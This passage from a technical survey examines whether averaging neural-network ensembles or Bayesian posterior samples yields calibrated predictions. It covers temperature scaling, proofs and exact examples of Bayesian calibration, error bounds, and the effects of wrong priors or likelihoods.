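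Not all networks need their confidence lowered. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) found in *Wisdom of Committees* that single classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were often slightly underconfident. Averaging the probabilities of such networks can only lower their mean confidence further.

### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Statisticians studied the same effect in human experts before the rise of deep learning. In *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, Hora (2004) proved that a weighted average of well-calibrated experts' distributions can only be worse calibrated than the experts. He also used data from a large risk study to show that an equal-weight average of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the individuals. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six,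 and only modestly after that.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts of event probabilities is uncalibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1. They concluded that an average needs recalibrating even when every forecast in it is calibrated.

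A simulation from that paper helps explain why. Two forecasters each see one of two independent pieces of evidence, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which follow standard normal distributions. The event has probability $\Phi(x_1 + x_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A forecaster who sees only $x_1$ should state $\Phi(x_1/\sqrt{2})$, and this forecast is calibrated. Suppose both forecasters state 0.80. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1.19, and the event's probability is $\Phi(2.38)$, or 0.99. The average of 0.80 is far too low because each forecaster has allowed for not knowing what the other saw. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that the ideal method would combine the evidence itself, but forecasters often reveal only their probabilities.

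Posterior samples all come from the same training data, so this story of divided evidence does not fit them well. The theorem still applies, since it requires only that the forecasts be calibrated and distinct. A short proof for two classes follows from an identity that Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived for networks. They define a "deviation from calibration" score for a predictor that gives class 1 the probability $p$, where $Y$ is 1 if class 1 is correct and 0 otherwise:

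$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

When a calibrated predictor gives probability $p$, its squared error averages $p(1-p)$, so its score is zero. In general, the score equals $\mathbb{E}[(2c-1)(c-a)]$, where $c$ is the confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the signed gap with more weight on confident predictions, and it is positive for overconfident predictors and negative for underconfident ones.

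Averaging reduces the squared error by the variance $V$ of the samples, as the Brier identity shows. It also raises $p(1-p)$ by the same amount. The score therefore falls by twice the mean variance:

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mathrm{DC}(p_s) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the running example, $V$ is 0.202 and the image's contribution to the score falls by 0.403, from 0.284 to −0.119. If every sample is calibrated and any two differ, the average has a negative score and is underconfident. Conversely, if the average is calibrated, the samples' mean score is $2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$, so they are overconfident as a group. The theorem rules out a calibrated average of distinct calibrated samples, but it is not an objection to Bayesian averaging itself, because posterior samples need not be calibrated.

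### Accuracy gains and calibrated members

The DC identity is not enough to answer the question when there are more than two classes, but Wu and Gales obtained a related result for top-class confidence. They call a predictor globally calibrated if its mean confidence over all cases equals its accuracy, so that its signed gap is zero. The mean confidence of an ensemble's average is at most the mean confidence of its members. If the average and every member are globally calibrated, these confidences equal the corresponding accuracies, so the average is no more accurate than its members are on average.

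An ensemble cannot have calibrated members, a calibrated average and a gain in accuracy all at once. Developers usually build ensembles for the gain in accuracy, so if they also want the average to be calibrated, the members have to be miscalibrated.

The same argument works within a smaller group of inputs, such as those on which the average has a confidence of 0.8, if the members are also calibrated on that group. They often are not. Wu and Gales found this in their simulation, and therefore consider it still an open theoretical question whether members should be calibrated.

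Their other propositions describe what calibrated members do and do not guarantee:

- If each member's mean probability for every class matches that class's frequency, the average's does too. An average can therefore be underconfident in its top-ranked answers while giving each class the right total probability over the whole test set.
- If the members group the inputs identically at every probability level and are all calibrated, the average is calibrated. Wu and Gales call this case trivial, and in fact it requires the members to make identical predictions.
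- With more than two classes, the members' global calibration does not determine the average's. Suppose that a member labels an image "cat" and the average labels it "dog". Moving some of that member's probability from "horse" to "dog" can leave its own confidence and accuracy unchanged while raising the average's confidence.

The test sets in the table above show that calibrated members can yield a miscalibrated average with two classes as well.

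Wu and Gales measured the effect by training ensembles of ten networks on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images, with another 5,000 held out for choosing temperatures. They used LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, along with two DenseNets and a wide ResNet, which are much deeper. The table gives ECE in percent for a single network, for the plain average, and for averages with temperature scaling before or after combination.

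| Network | Single network | Plain average | Scaled before averaging | Scaled after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.86 | 11.55 | 3.24 | 2.19 |
| DenseNet-100 | 11.72 | 2.54 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.41 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 4.76 | 3.22 | 1.88 | 1.82 |

Single LeNets were close to calibrated, and averaging quadrupled their ECE. Averaging also raised their accuracy from 42.1 to 49.2 percent, and that gain alone would make the average of calibrated members underconfident by 7.1 points. Single DenseNets were heavily overconfident, and averaging removed most of their calibration error. So little error remained for DenseNet-121 that temperature scaling made hardly any difference. On CIFAR-10, averaging also raised LeNet's ECE, from 2.1 to 9.2 percent, but lowered that of the other three networks from between 2.6 and 3.0 percent to below 0.7 percent.

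Wu and Gales calibrated the individual members and then averaged their predictions. The members' reliability curves were close to the diagonal, but the average's curve was above it for LeNet, DenseNet and ResNet, so all three averages were underconfident.

Mixing different architectures can make this much worse. An equally weighted combination of all four architectures, each calibrated beforehand, had an ECE of 12.2 percent. Leaving out LeNet, the least accurate, reduced the ECE to 1.9 percent. LeNet's top class often differs from that of the others, and each such difference lowers the combined confidence.

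### Deep ensembles with more and less confident members

Rahaman and Thiery ran a more direct test of the effect of the members' confidence. They trained ResNets on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and compared averages of the same networks with and without temperature scaling:

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
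| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members first more than doubled the ECE of their average. That average had about six times the ECE of the calibrated networks themselves, even though its log loss was lower, as Jensen's inequality requires. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points, so more than half of the 13.2-point calibration error would probably have appeared even if confidence had not fallen.

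Averaging probably made the unscaled networks underconfident too. They were overconfident by at most 9.8 points before averaging, and accuracy then rose by 7.6 points, which leaves at most 2.2 points of overall overconfidence even before counting the fall in confidence. The ECE of 5.9 after averaging must therefore include underconfidence at some confidence levels, and is probably mostly underconfidence.

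The overshoot is larger when the single networks are already underconfident. Mixup, a form of data augmentation that trains networks on blends of two images and their labels, tends to make them so. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and validation, single networks trained with mixup had an ECE of 7.0 percent. Averaging 30 of them raised the ECE to 13.9 percent, and fitting one temperature to that average lowered it to about 3.3 percent.

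Rahaman and Thiery found a change in the same direction for two approximate Bayesian methods, again with mixup. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights visited during training and draws networks from it, while Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at prediction time. On CIFAR-100, averaging 20 networks raised ECE from 3.3 to 5.5 percent for SWAG and from 4.9 to 9.1 percent for dropout. Networks drawn by these methods are more like posterior samples than separately trained networks are, but mixup had changed their confidence, so we can't infer from these results whether samples from an exact posterior need the correction.

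### Temperature scaling before or after averaging

Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from mixing up two meanings of "calibrating before averaging". It can mean fitting each member's temperature to make that member calibrated, or choosing the temperatures that work best for the average and applying them to the members before averaging.

Rahaman and Thiery got the ECE of 13.2 percent by fitting a temperature to each member separately. When they instead chose one shared temperature to calibrate the average, the members were slightly overconfident and the average was nearly calibrated. This worked about as well as scaling after averaging, which they call "pool-then-calibrate" and recommend because it is simpler.

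Wu and Gales evidently also used temperatures that suit the average when they scaled before averaging. Their single DenseNet-121s were overconfident by several points, so calibrating them individually should have made the average clearly underconfident, yet its ECE stayed at 1.6 percent. Scaling after averaging was clearly better only for LeNet. The differences for the other networks were within the variation between runs.

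In other studies, too, it made little difference whether the temperature was applied before or after averaging when the average was the target. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that, at the best temperatures, applying the temperature before averaging usually gave ensembles a slightly lower log loss on CIFAR-100. The two orders performed comparably in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. A shared temperature improved calibration for image, table and text classifiers, often modestly, but could worsen it for a network that classified graphs.

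The same paper tested a way to avoid the problem during training. Developers often stop training a network when its own score on held-out data stops improving. The alternative was to stop training all members when the ensemble's score stopped improving, which meant training for longer. This generally worsened the members' calibration but lowered the ensemble's error and log loss. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit.

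Temperature scaling does not always help. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that plain averaging improved predictions more consistently than temperature scaling did. On one dataset, about the paths of cracks through a material, scaling before averaging gave much worse results than averaging alone.

For very confident samples, the order of scaling and averaging does matter. In the running example, applying a temperature of 0.5 before averaging changes the samples' probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, but raises their average only from 0.696 to 0.700. No temperature applied before averaging can raise the average above 0.7, the majority's share of the samples. Applying the same temperature after averaging raises it to 0.84. So if an average of near-certain samples is underconfident, as the HMC average was,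 scaling the samples first can do little to correct it.

Rahaman and Thiery found that the best temperature for the average was below 1 in all their experiments, so the average needed sharpening. They suggest that a related mechanism may explain why cold posteriors, which concentrate on networks that fit the training data better, have given better predictions than ordinary posteriors.

Another limitation of a single temperature is that it cannot raise confidence on images where the samples disagree without also raising it where they agree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) set out to remove this limitation in *JUCAL*. Suppose a developer wants to raise the average in the running example from 0.696 to 0.863. Applying a temperature of 0.45 after averaging does this, but it also raises the average from 0.99 to 0.99996 wherever the samples all give 0.99. If one in a hundred of these unanimous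 answers is wrong, the average is now severely overconfident on them.

Heiss and colleagues use two constants instead of one. The first, $c_1$, is an ordinary temperature for all members. The second, $c_2$, expands or shrinks the differences between the members' logits $f_m(x)$ and their mean $\bar f(x)$ before the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x) + c_2\, f_m(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

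With both constants at 1, this is the plain average of the $M$ members. Setting $c_2$ to 0 replaces every member with the mean logits, which gives a confidence of 0.863 in the running example and leaves it at 0.99 for images on which the members agree. If the members are too similar, a $c_2$ above 1 increases their disagreement. Both constants are fitted by minimising log loss on held-out data.

On text classification tasks, Heiss and colleagues report log losses up to 15 percent lower than those of existing calibration methods. In some cases, an ensemble of five with two constants outperformed temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. They say the method extends easily to Bayesian neural networks, but their experiments used fine-tuned language models rather than posterior samples.

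## When the average is calibrated and the samples are not

If the samples come from a correct posterior, averaging them removes their overconfidence and gives a calibrated prediction. Samples that differ from the average are not calibrated. The proof is short, and most of the disagreement is about its premises.

### The argument

The argument needs three premises:

1. The true weights $w^*$ come from the prior $p(w)$.
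2. The network with weights $w^*$ generates every label, during training and afterwards. An image $x$ gets label $k$ with probability $p(k \mid x, w^*)$, independently of the other labels, and the choice of images carries no information about $w^*$.
3. Posterior samples come from the exact posterior, and only the image and the training data connect them with the new label.

By Bayes' rule, the true weights $w^*$ then follow the posterior given the training data $D$, so they behave like one more posterior sample. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, uses this fact to test sampling software. The user simulates parameters from the prior, simulates data from those parameters and runs the sampler on the data. Over many repetitions, the simulated value of a parameter should be equally likely to take any rank among the sampler's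 draws. The test can reveal a faulty sampler but not a bad prior or likelihood, because the data are simulated from that same prior and likelihood.

Let $m_k$ be the average's probability for class $k$, with so many samples that sampling error is negligible. Because $w^*$ has the posterior as its distribution,

$$\Pr(Y = k \mid x, D) = \int p(k \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw = m_k$$

Over many problems, with true weights newly drawn for each, the average will sometimes give class $k$ a probability of $q$. In each such case the label is $k$ with probability $q$, so class $k$ occurs with frequency $q$ across these cases. The same reasoning applies to the whole list of class probabilities, so the average is fully calibrated.

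For a posterior sample $s$, which gives class $k$ the probability $p_{sk}$, the result is different. Once the image and the training data are fixed, the draw of the sample has no bearing on the label. Among cases where the sample gives class $k$ a probability of $q$, the label frequency is therefore

$$\Pr(Y = k \mid p_{sk} = q) = \mathbb{E}[\,m_k \mid p_{sk} = q\,]$$

Suppose 70 percent of posterior samples give "cat" a probability of 0.99 on some image and 30 percent give it 0.01. The average is 0.696, and over repeated problems of this kind, the image shows a cat in 69.6 percent of cases. A sample that gives "cat" 0.99 is right in 69.6 percent of these cases, and one that gives "dog" 0.99 is right in 30.4 percent.

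At $q = 1$ the label frequency can only be lower than the stated probability, unless practically the whole posterior agrees. At $q = 0$ it can only be higher. In between, the pull towards the middle holds as a trend. The sample's probability equals $m_k$ plus a deviation that averages zero on every image, so the best straight line through a plot of label frequency against stated probability has the slope

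$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(m_k) + \mathbb{E}[V_k]}$$

where $V_k$ is the variance of the samples' probabilities on an image. A calibrated predictor has a slope of 1, which requires $V_k$ to be zero. Individual levels can depart from the trend. If a sample gives 0.6 to images on which most of the posterior gives 0.95, the label frequency there will be near 0.95, and the sample is underconfident at that level.

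Over all cases together, the direction is certain for any number of classes:

$$\text{samples' accuracy} \;\le\; \text{average's accuracy} \;=\; \text{average's confidence} \;\le\; \text{samples' confidence}$$

All four quantities are means over the cases. The inequality on the left holds because no choice of class can be correct more often than the class with the highest true probability, which is the average's top class. The equality holds because the average is calibrated, and the inequality on the right is the confidence inequality. Averaging therefore removes all of the samples' overall overconfidence.

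### An exact example

A case with two classes and one unknown number can be solved exactly. Suppose each image reduces to a number $x$, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 if $x$ is above a threshold $t^*$ and 0 otherwise. The prior on the threshold is uniform over the same range, and there are no training data yet, so the posterior equals the prior.

Each posterior sample is a threshold $t$ that gives label 1 probability 1 when $x$ is above $t$ and 0 when it is below. Since the share of thresholds below $x$ is $x$, the average gives label 1 probability $m = x$, which is uniform between 0 and 1 across images.

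On an image with average $m$, a sample chooses label 1 with probability $m$, and the label is 1 with the same probability. They match with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and the average's top choice is right with probability $\max(m, 1-m)$. Over all images,

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(m^2 + (1-m)^2\bigr)\,dm = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 \max(m, 1-m)\,dm = \frac{3}{4}$$

| | One sample | Average |
|---|---|---|
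| Mean confidence | 1 | 3/4 |
| Accuracy | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| ECE | 1/3 | 0 |
| Brier score | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean log loss | infinite | 1/2 |

Every sample is certain about every image and wrong about a third of them. The true label is 1 for two thirds of the images where a sample gives label 1 a probability of 1, and for one third of the images where it gives label 1 a probability of 0. The frequency of label 1 therefore rises by only 1/3 as the stated probability goes from 0 to 1, which matches the slope formula with $\mathrm{Var}(m) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[V] = 1/6$. Averaging lowers confidence by 1/4 and raises accuracy by 1/12, which together close the gap of 1/3 between a sample's confidence and its accuracy.

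Training data narrow the threshold's possible range to the gap between the highest $x$ with label 0 and the lowest $x$ with label 1. Outside that gap, all samples predict the correct label. Inside it, the posterior is again uniform, so the same fractions apply.

### Errors of one sample and of the ideal classifier

No classifier can have a lower expected error rate than the average if the premises hold, so the average's top choice is the ideal Bayes classifier. A single random sample can't be much worse. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, compared the two for problems with two classes and noise-free labels. Their "Bayes algorithm" follows the majority of the posterior, while their "Gibbs algorithm" draws one hypothesis from it and uses that. On an image where a share $m$ of the posterior favours label 1, the Bayes algorithm errs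 with probability $\min(m, 1-m)$ and the Gibbs algorithm with probability $2m(1-m)$. These satisfy

$$\min(m, 1-m) \;\le\; 2m(1-m) \;\le\; 2\min(m, 1-m)$$

The middle term equals twice the smaller share times the larger share. The larger share lies between 1/2 and 1, so a random sample errs at least as often as the ideal classifier and at most twice as often. In the threshold example, the ideal classifier's error rate is 1/4 and a random sample's is 1/3.

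Haussler and colleagues also showed that both error rates are at most half the expected information, in bits, from the new label. In the threshold example, the label provides 0.72 bits on average, so the bound is 0.36, slightly above the sample's error rate.

The factor of two extends to noisy labels and many classes if the sampled network draws its answer at random from its predicted probabilities. It then chooses class $k$ with overall probability $m_k$ and errs with probability $1 - \sum_k m_k^2$, which is at most $1 - m_{\max}^2$ and so at most $2(1 - m_{\max})$. Classifiers normally output their top class instead. This makes almost no difference when each network is nearly certain, but the bound can fail when some are not. Suppose 80 percent of the posterior gives label 1 a probability of 1 and the rest gives it just under 0.5. The average gives label 1 a probability of about 0.9 and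 errs 10 percent of the time, while a random sample's top class is wrong 26 percent of the time.

A different inequality, with the two error rates swapped, needs no premises about the prior or the likelihood. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives it as a "pessimistic" result: the posterior majority errs at most twice as often as a random sample, because at least half the samples must be wrong whenever the majority is. This limits how much worse the majority can be than a random sample, but not how much better. For example, if seven samples in ten are right on every image, the majority never errs, while a random sample errs 30 percent of the time. Limiting how much better the majority can be requires a link between the samples and the truth.

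On CIFAR-10, single HMC samples erred about 1.8 to 2.1 times as often as their average, judging by the accuracies given earlier. A ratio close to the limit is consistent with an underconfident average, since the majority's accuracy then exceeds its share of the posterior.

### Twice the excess loss

For squared error the factor is exactly two. Under the premises, the true network's output $X$ and a sample's output $X'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and for any such pair

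$$\mathbb{E}(X - X')^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}(X - \mathbb{E}X)^2$$

The left side is the sample's squared distance from the truth, and the expectation on the right is the squared distance of the average from the truth. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) uses this identity to save computation. Each posterior sample took on the order of 100 seconds on a GPU. Estimating the average directly would have required many samples for every dataset, and halving the squared error of a single sample gave the same answer.

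A similar result holds for log loss when the training set is large and the model is "regular", meaning that exactly one set of weights $w^*$ gives the true distribution and that moving away from it in any direction makes the predictions worse by an amount proportional to the squared distance. A predictor's excess log loss is its log loss minus that of the true probabilities. For weights $w$ near $w^*$, it is about $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top J\,(w - w^*)$, where the matrix $J$ measures the curvature.

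With $d$ weights and $n$ training examples, the centre of the posterior misses $w^*$ by a random error with covariance $J^{-1}/n$. That error costs $d/(2n)$ in log loss. A sample then deviates from the centre by a further random amount with the same covariance, which costs another $d/(2n)$, so its expected excess is $d/n$. To find the average's excess, let $f(w)$ be the log loss of weights $w$ on a new case minus that of the true weights. For small $f$,

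$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[e^{-f(w)}\bigr] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_w[f(w)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_w[f(w)]$$

The mean of $f$ over new cases is the sample's excess, $d/n$, and the posterior variance of $f$ also averages $d/n$. Subtracting half the variance gives an excess of $d/(2n)$ for the model average. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.01 for a sample and 0.005 for the model average.

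Neural networks are not regular, because many different weights produce the same outputs. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, derived formulas that also cover such "singular" models. At a posterior temperature of 1, they reduce to

$$\text{average: } \frac{\lambda}{n}, \qquad \text{sample: } \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

for the expected excess log loss, up to terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. The number $\lambda$ describes how quickly the prior probability of nearly correct weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Papers such as *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) call it the RLCT, for real log canonical threshold. The "singular fluctuation" $\nu$ is half the expected value of a sum over the training examples, where each term is the posterior variance of the log-probability of that example's label.

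The factor is $1 + \nu/\lambda$. In regular models $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, so the factor is two. In singular models they generally differ, and the factor can be larger or smaller than two. Redundant weights can make $\lambda$ much smaller than $d/2$. For example, the toy network has two weights, so $d/2$ is 1, but its output depends only on their product $ab$. When the true product is zero, $\lambda$ is 1/2, as if the network had one weight.

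Watanabe compared the theory with simulations for four model sizes. The predicted excess loss of the average ran from 0.027 to 0.034, and the measured values were within about 5 percent of the predictions. The comparison has no figures for single samples, so it supports the formula for $\lambda$ but does not test the factor. The paper also proves that the gap between a sample's loss and the average's loss tends to the same value on the training data as on new data. A researcher with enough data could therefore estimate the gap without a test set.

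None of these formulas gives usable numbers for the CIFAR-10 experiment. A standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and with 40,960 training images the regular formula predicts an excess log loss of 3.3 for the average, more than ten times the HMC average's total log loss. The factor of two also requires a posterior narrow enough for the approximation to work. In the threshold example the posterior is wide, and a sample's log loss is infinite while the average's is 1/2.

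### A wrong prior or likelihood

Nobody believes that the process behind photographs and their labels is a ResNet-20 with random weights. A critic can accept the proof and deny that it applies to any real classifier. The threshold example shows how a wrong prior matters. The following table keeps the uniform prior but lets the true threshold come from other distributions:

| True threshold | Sample's accuracy | Average's accuracy | Average's confidence | Average's signed gap |
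|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.747 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Within 0.1 of either end | 0.547 | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

The samples are certain and overconfident in all three rows, while the average is calibrated only in the top row. When the true thresholds lie near the middle, the prior spreads its probability too widely, so the average is underconfident. Single samples then err five times as often as the average, well above the factor of two. The HMC results also show overconfident samples and an underconfident average, although other faults could produce this pattern too. When the true thresholds lie near the ends, the average is overconfident, and averaging hardly improves accuracy.

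Training data can repair this kind of mistake. In the middle row, once the training examples confine the threshold to a gap somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the posterior and the true distribution are both uniform over that gap, so the average is calibrated from then on. Haussler and colleagues proved a general bound on how much a wrong prior can matter. Using the wrong prior $P$ in place of the true prior $Q$ raises their limit on the expected number of mistakes by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to $P$, a measure of how badly $P$ fits draws from $Q$. If $P$ gives every function at least a millionth of the probability that $Q$ gives it, the limit rises by no more than 20 mistakes, however long the sequence. The bound concerns errors and not calibration, but it shows that a wrong prior need not do lasting harm if it doesn't rule out the truth.

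More data do not fix a wrong likelihood. Suppose every network in the model has a confidence of 0.99 on every image, but the people who labelled the images made random mistakes on one in ten. With enough data, all posterior samples agree on the best classifier. Each sample and their average then have a confidence of 0.99 but match only 90 percent of the labels. Averaging can't correct this overconfidence because the samples no longer disagree.

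Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, worked out the losses for wrong models that are otherwise regular. If excess log loss now means the loss above that of the best network in the model, then the average's excess is still $d/(2n)$, but a sample's becomes

$$\frac{d + \mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})}{2n}$$

The matrix $I$ measures how much the slope of the log-probability varies from case to case, and it equals $J$ if the model contains the truth. For example, if a model assumes that measurements scatter around an unknown mean with variance 1 but the real variance is $s^2$, a sample's excess loss is $1 + s^2$ times the average's. This factor is 1.25 when $s^2 = 0.25$ and 5 when $s^2 = 4$. In both cases the average approaches the best member of the model, which has the wrong variance.

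A misspecified posterior can even favour models that make more errors than others in the same family. *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining* (2008) describes a problem in which the logistic model with the best expected log loss always predicts class 0. Other logistic models make fewer errors, but the ordinary posterior does not favour them, because the likelihood depends on the predicted probabilities and not on whether the most probable class is correct. The paper recommends replacing the likelihood with a term based on the classification error. That may lower the error rate, but the result is no longer the distribution of the true weights given the data, so the calibration argument doesn't apply to it.

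### Many problems or one

The proof shows that the average is calibrated over many problems, each with its own true weights, but a user has only one problem. In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 0.9. The average gives label 1 a probability of 0.7 on all images with $x = 0.7$, but all of these images have label 0. Over all images, its mean confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.60. If the true threshold were 0.5, its accuracy would be 1 at the same mean confidence. Overconfidence on some problems and underconfidence on others cancel only over many problems.

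Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved a theorem about a single sequence of events. A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, after learning what happened on all previous days. Someone selects a set of test days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as "all days with a forecast near 30 percent". Let $\pi_k$ be the mean forecast on the test days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of these days on which it rained. If the test days never run out, then

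$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

with probability one. The proof relies on the fact that each day's forecast error has an expected value of zero given the past. A running sum of the errors on the test days, with each divided by the number of test days so far, has a variance of at most $\pi^2/24$ (with $\pi$ here the usual constant). The sum therefore settles down, which forces the difference between $p_k$ and $\pi_k$ towards zero.

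One limitation of the theorem for neural networks is that it assumes feedback, and a classifier that developers train once and then run on 10,000 test images gets none. If the true threshold is 0.9, a forecaster who saw each label would quickly narrow the posterior to a small gap around 0.9 and stop assigning a probability of 0.7 to images at $x = 0.7$. Without feedback, the forecaster would keep assigning 0.7 to those images. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) likewise conclude that a consistent Bayesian who gets feedback always expects to be calibrated, while one who gets none expects this only under a further condition.

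The other limitation is that "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's own beliefs. Oakes (1985) showed that any forecasting rule fails under some possible process, one that produces rain with a frequency other than $a$ on the days when the forecast is $a$. Kadane gives a more extreme example in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day has consistent beliefs and expects to be calibrated.

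Dawid found this troubling because a forecaster who gives zero probability to being miscalibrated can never treat a bad record as evidence of miscalibration. He thought the difficulty was harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users adopt it tentatively and change it when its predictions conflict with reality. A neural network is also a constructed system, so developers can test the premises by checking its calibration on held-out images, and can rescale the average's probabilities if it fails.

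Passing a calibration test is weaker evidence than failing one. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that rain is equally likely every day and estimates the rate from past days. The forecasts settle at the long-run frequency and pass the ordinary test even if rain tends to follow rain. The error shows up only when the test is restricted to days after rain. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as a criterion for judging the probability of any event. It proposes a definition that applies to a person's whole body of opinion, under which every consistent set of opinions is well calibrated. That definition removes the conflict, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a classifier, because every consistent forecaster meets it.

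A single problem can still contain many repetitions. If the images fall into 1,000 groups, each with its own independent threshold, one test set covers 1,000 small problems, and the mistakes in different groups largely cancel. CIFAR-10 presumably lies somewhere between one threshold and thousands, since an error about one kind of cat affects many photographs. Resampling the test images therefore understates the uncertainty in a test of the premises, because every resample shares the same true labelling function. The HMC average's underconfidence of about six points is evidence against the premises, but weaker evidence than the same gap would be across 10,000 independent cases.

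### More weights than data

Dawid also described conditions under which forecasts become calibrated in fact and not only in the forecaster's opinion. The model must contain the true distribution, the prior must not exclude it, and the data must eventually determine the parameters. The posterior then concentrates on the true distribution. Large neural networks may not meet the last condition, because many functions fit the training set equally well but differ on other inputs.

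Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied this in two-layer networks that predict a number. They gave the final-layer weights a normal prior and restricted the inner weights to a finite list of candidates. For each candidate, the final layer is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression with an exact solution. The full prediction is a weighted mixture of these solutions, so it has no sampling error.

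With 200,000 random candidates, the mixture often had several peaks. In some of the smaller problems, up to 98 percent of the candidates had a noticeable weight. In larger problems where the number of training examples was close to the width of the final layer, a single candidate often dominated. Fisher and Marzouk then constructed 1,000 candidates that fit the training data equally well. These still disagreed on new inputs. When they enlarged the training set, the input dimension and the network in proportion, the prediction did not narrow, and for fixed proportions its variance grew. They conclude that the full Bayesian prediction "may be poorly calibrated", and that approximations with a single peak are overconfident because they leave out real uncertainty.

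The experiments support the finding about width better than the one about calibration. A wide prediction is uninformative, but it is still calibrated if the true functions vary as much as the prediction does. Fisher and Marzouk do not compare the stated probabilities with how often outcomes occurred. They also built their 1,000 candidates from the training labels, so the prior in that experiment depends on the data, and the true function can't be a draw from it in the sense the proof requires.

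The calibration proof holds for any number of weights, even for a network with a million weights and ten training examples, and the threshold example has no training data. But a large network loses the protection that data give against a wrong prior. If many functions are consistent with the training set, the prior determines how much probability each one gets, and the average is only as well calibrated as the prior allows.

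## Why a sampled network is confident

The prior may also determine how confident each sampled network is. Izmailov and colleagues proposed this to explain why the prior's width had so little effect on their results. They tested normal priors with different variances on CIFAR-10 and on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, drawing 40 samples from one HMC chain for each prior. Very narrow priors hurt the model average's performance, but it hardly changed over a wide range of larger variances. At every variance, the average beat a single network trained by SGD.

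### From a wide prior to confident networks

Their explanation has three steps:

1. A wide prior favours large weights, which produce large logits and therefore probabilities near 0 or 1. It amounts to a strong belief that the "true" classifier, the one a network would learn from unlimited data, makes confident predictions.
2. The network is flexible enough to reach any training accuracy. Confident networks can fit the labels too, so the likelihood does not overrule the belief.
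3. Most of the posterior probability then belongs to very confident networks.

Once the prior is wide enough, the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that widening it further changes little. Suppose a two-class network's logit for some image has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The confidence exceeds 0.99 if the logit is above 4.6 or below −4.6. Almost no draws from the prior reach that level when $\sigma = 1$, but 65 percent do when $\sigma = 10$ and 96 percent do when $\sigma = 100$. Widening the prior beyond that mainly affects the remaining 4 percent.

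Izmailov and colleagues present this as "one possible explanation" and say only that nearly every sampled network "may be highly overconfident". They did not measure how the samples' confidence changes with the prior's width. Their samples were overconfident as a group, but that does not show that the prior caused it.

The training labels may also make a sampled network confident. A network that gives each of the 40,960 training labels a probability of 0.999 has a log-likelihood of −41, while one that gives each label 0.9 has −4,316. Among networks that fit the labels, the likelihood therefore strongly favours the confident ones, whatever the prior. However, far more weight settings give a mediocre fit than a nearly perfect one, which favours less confident networks. Izmailov and colleagues accordingly describe HMC samples as having a suboptimal training loss.

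### Networks drawn from the prior

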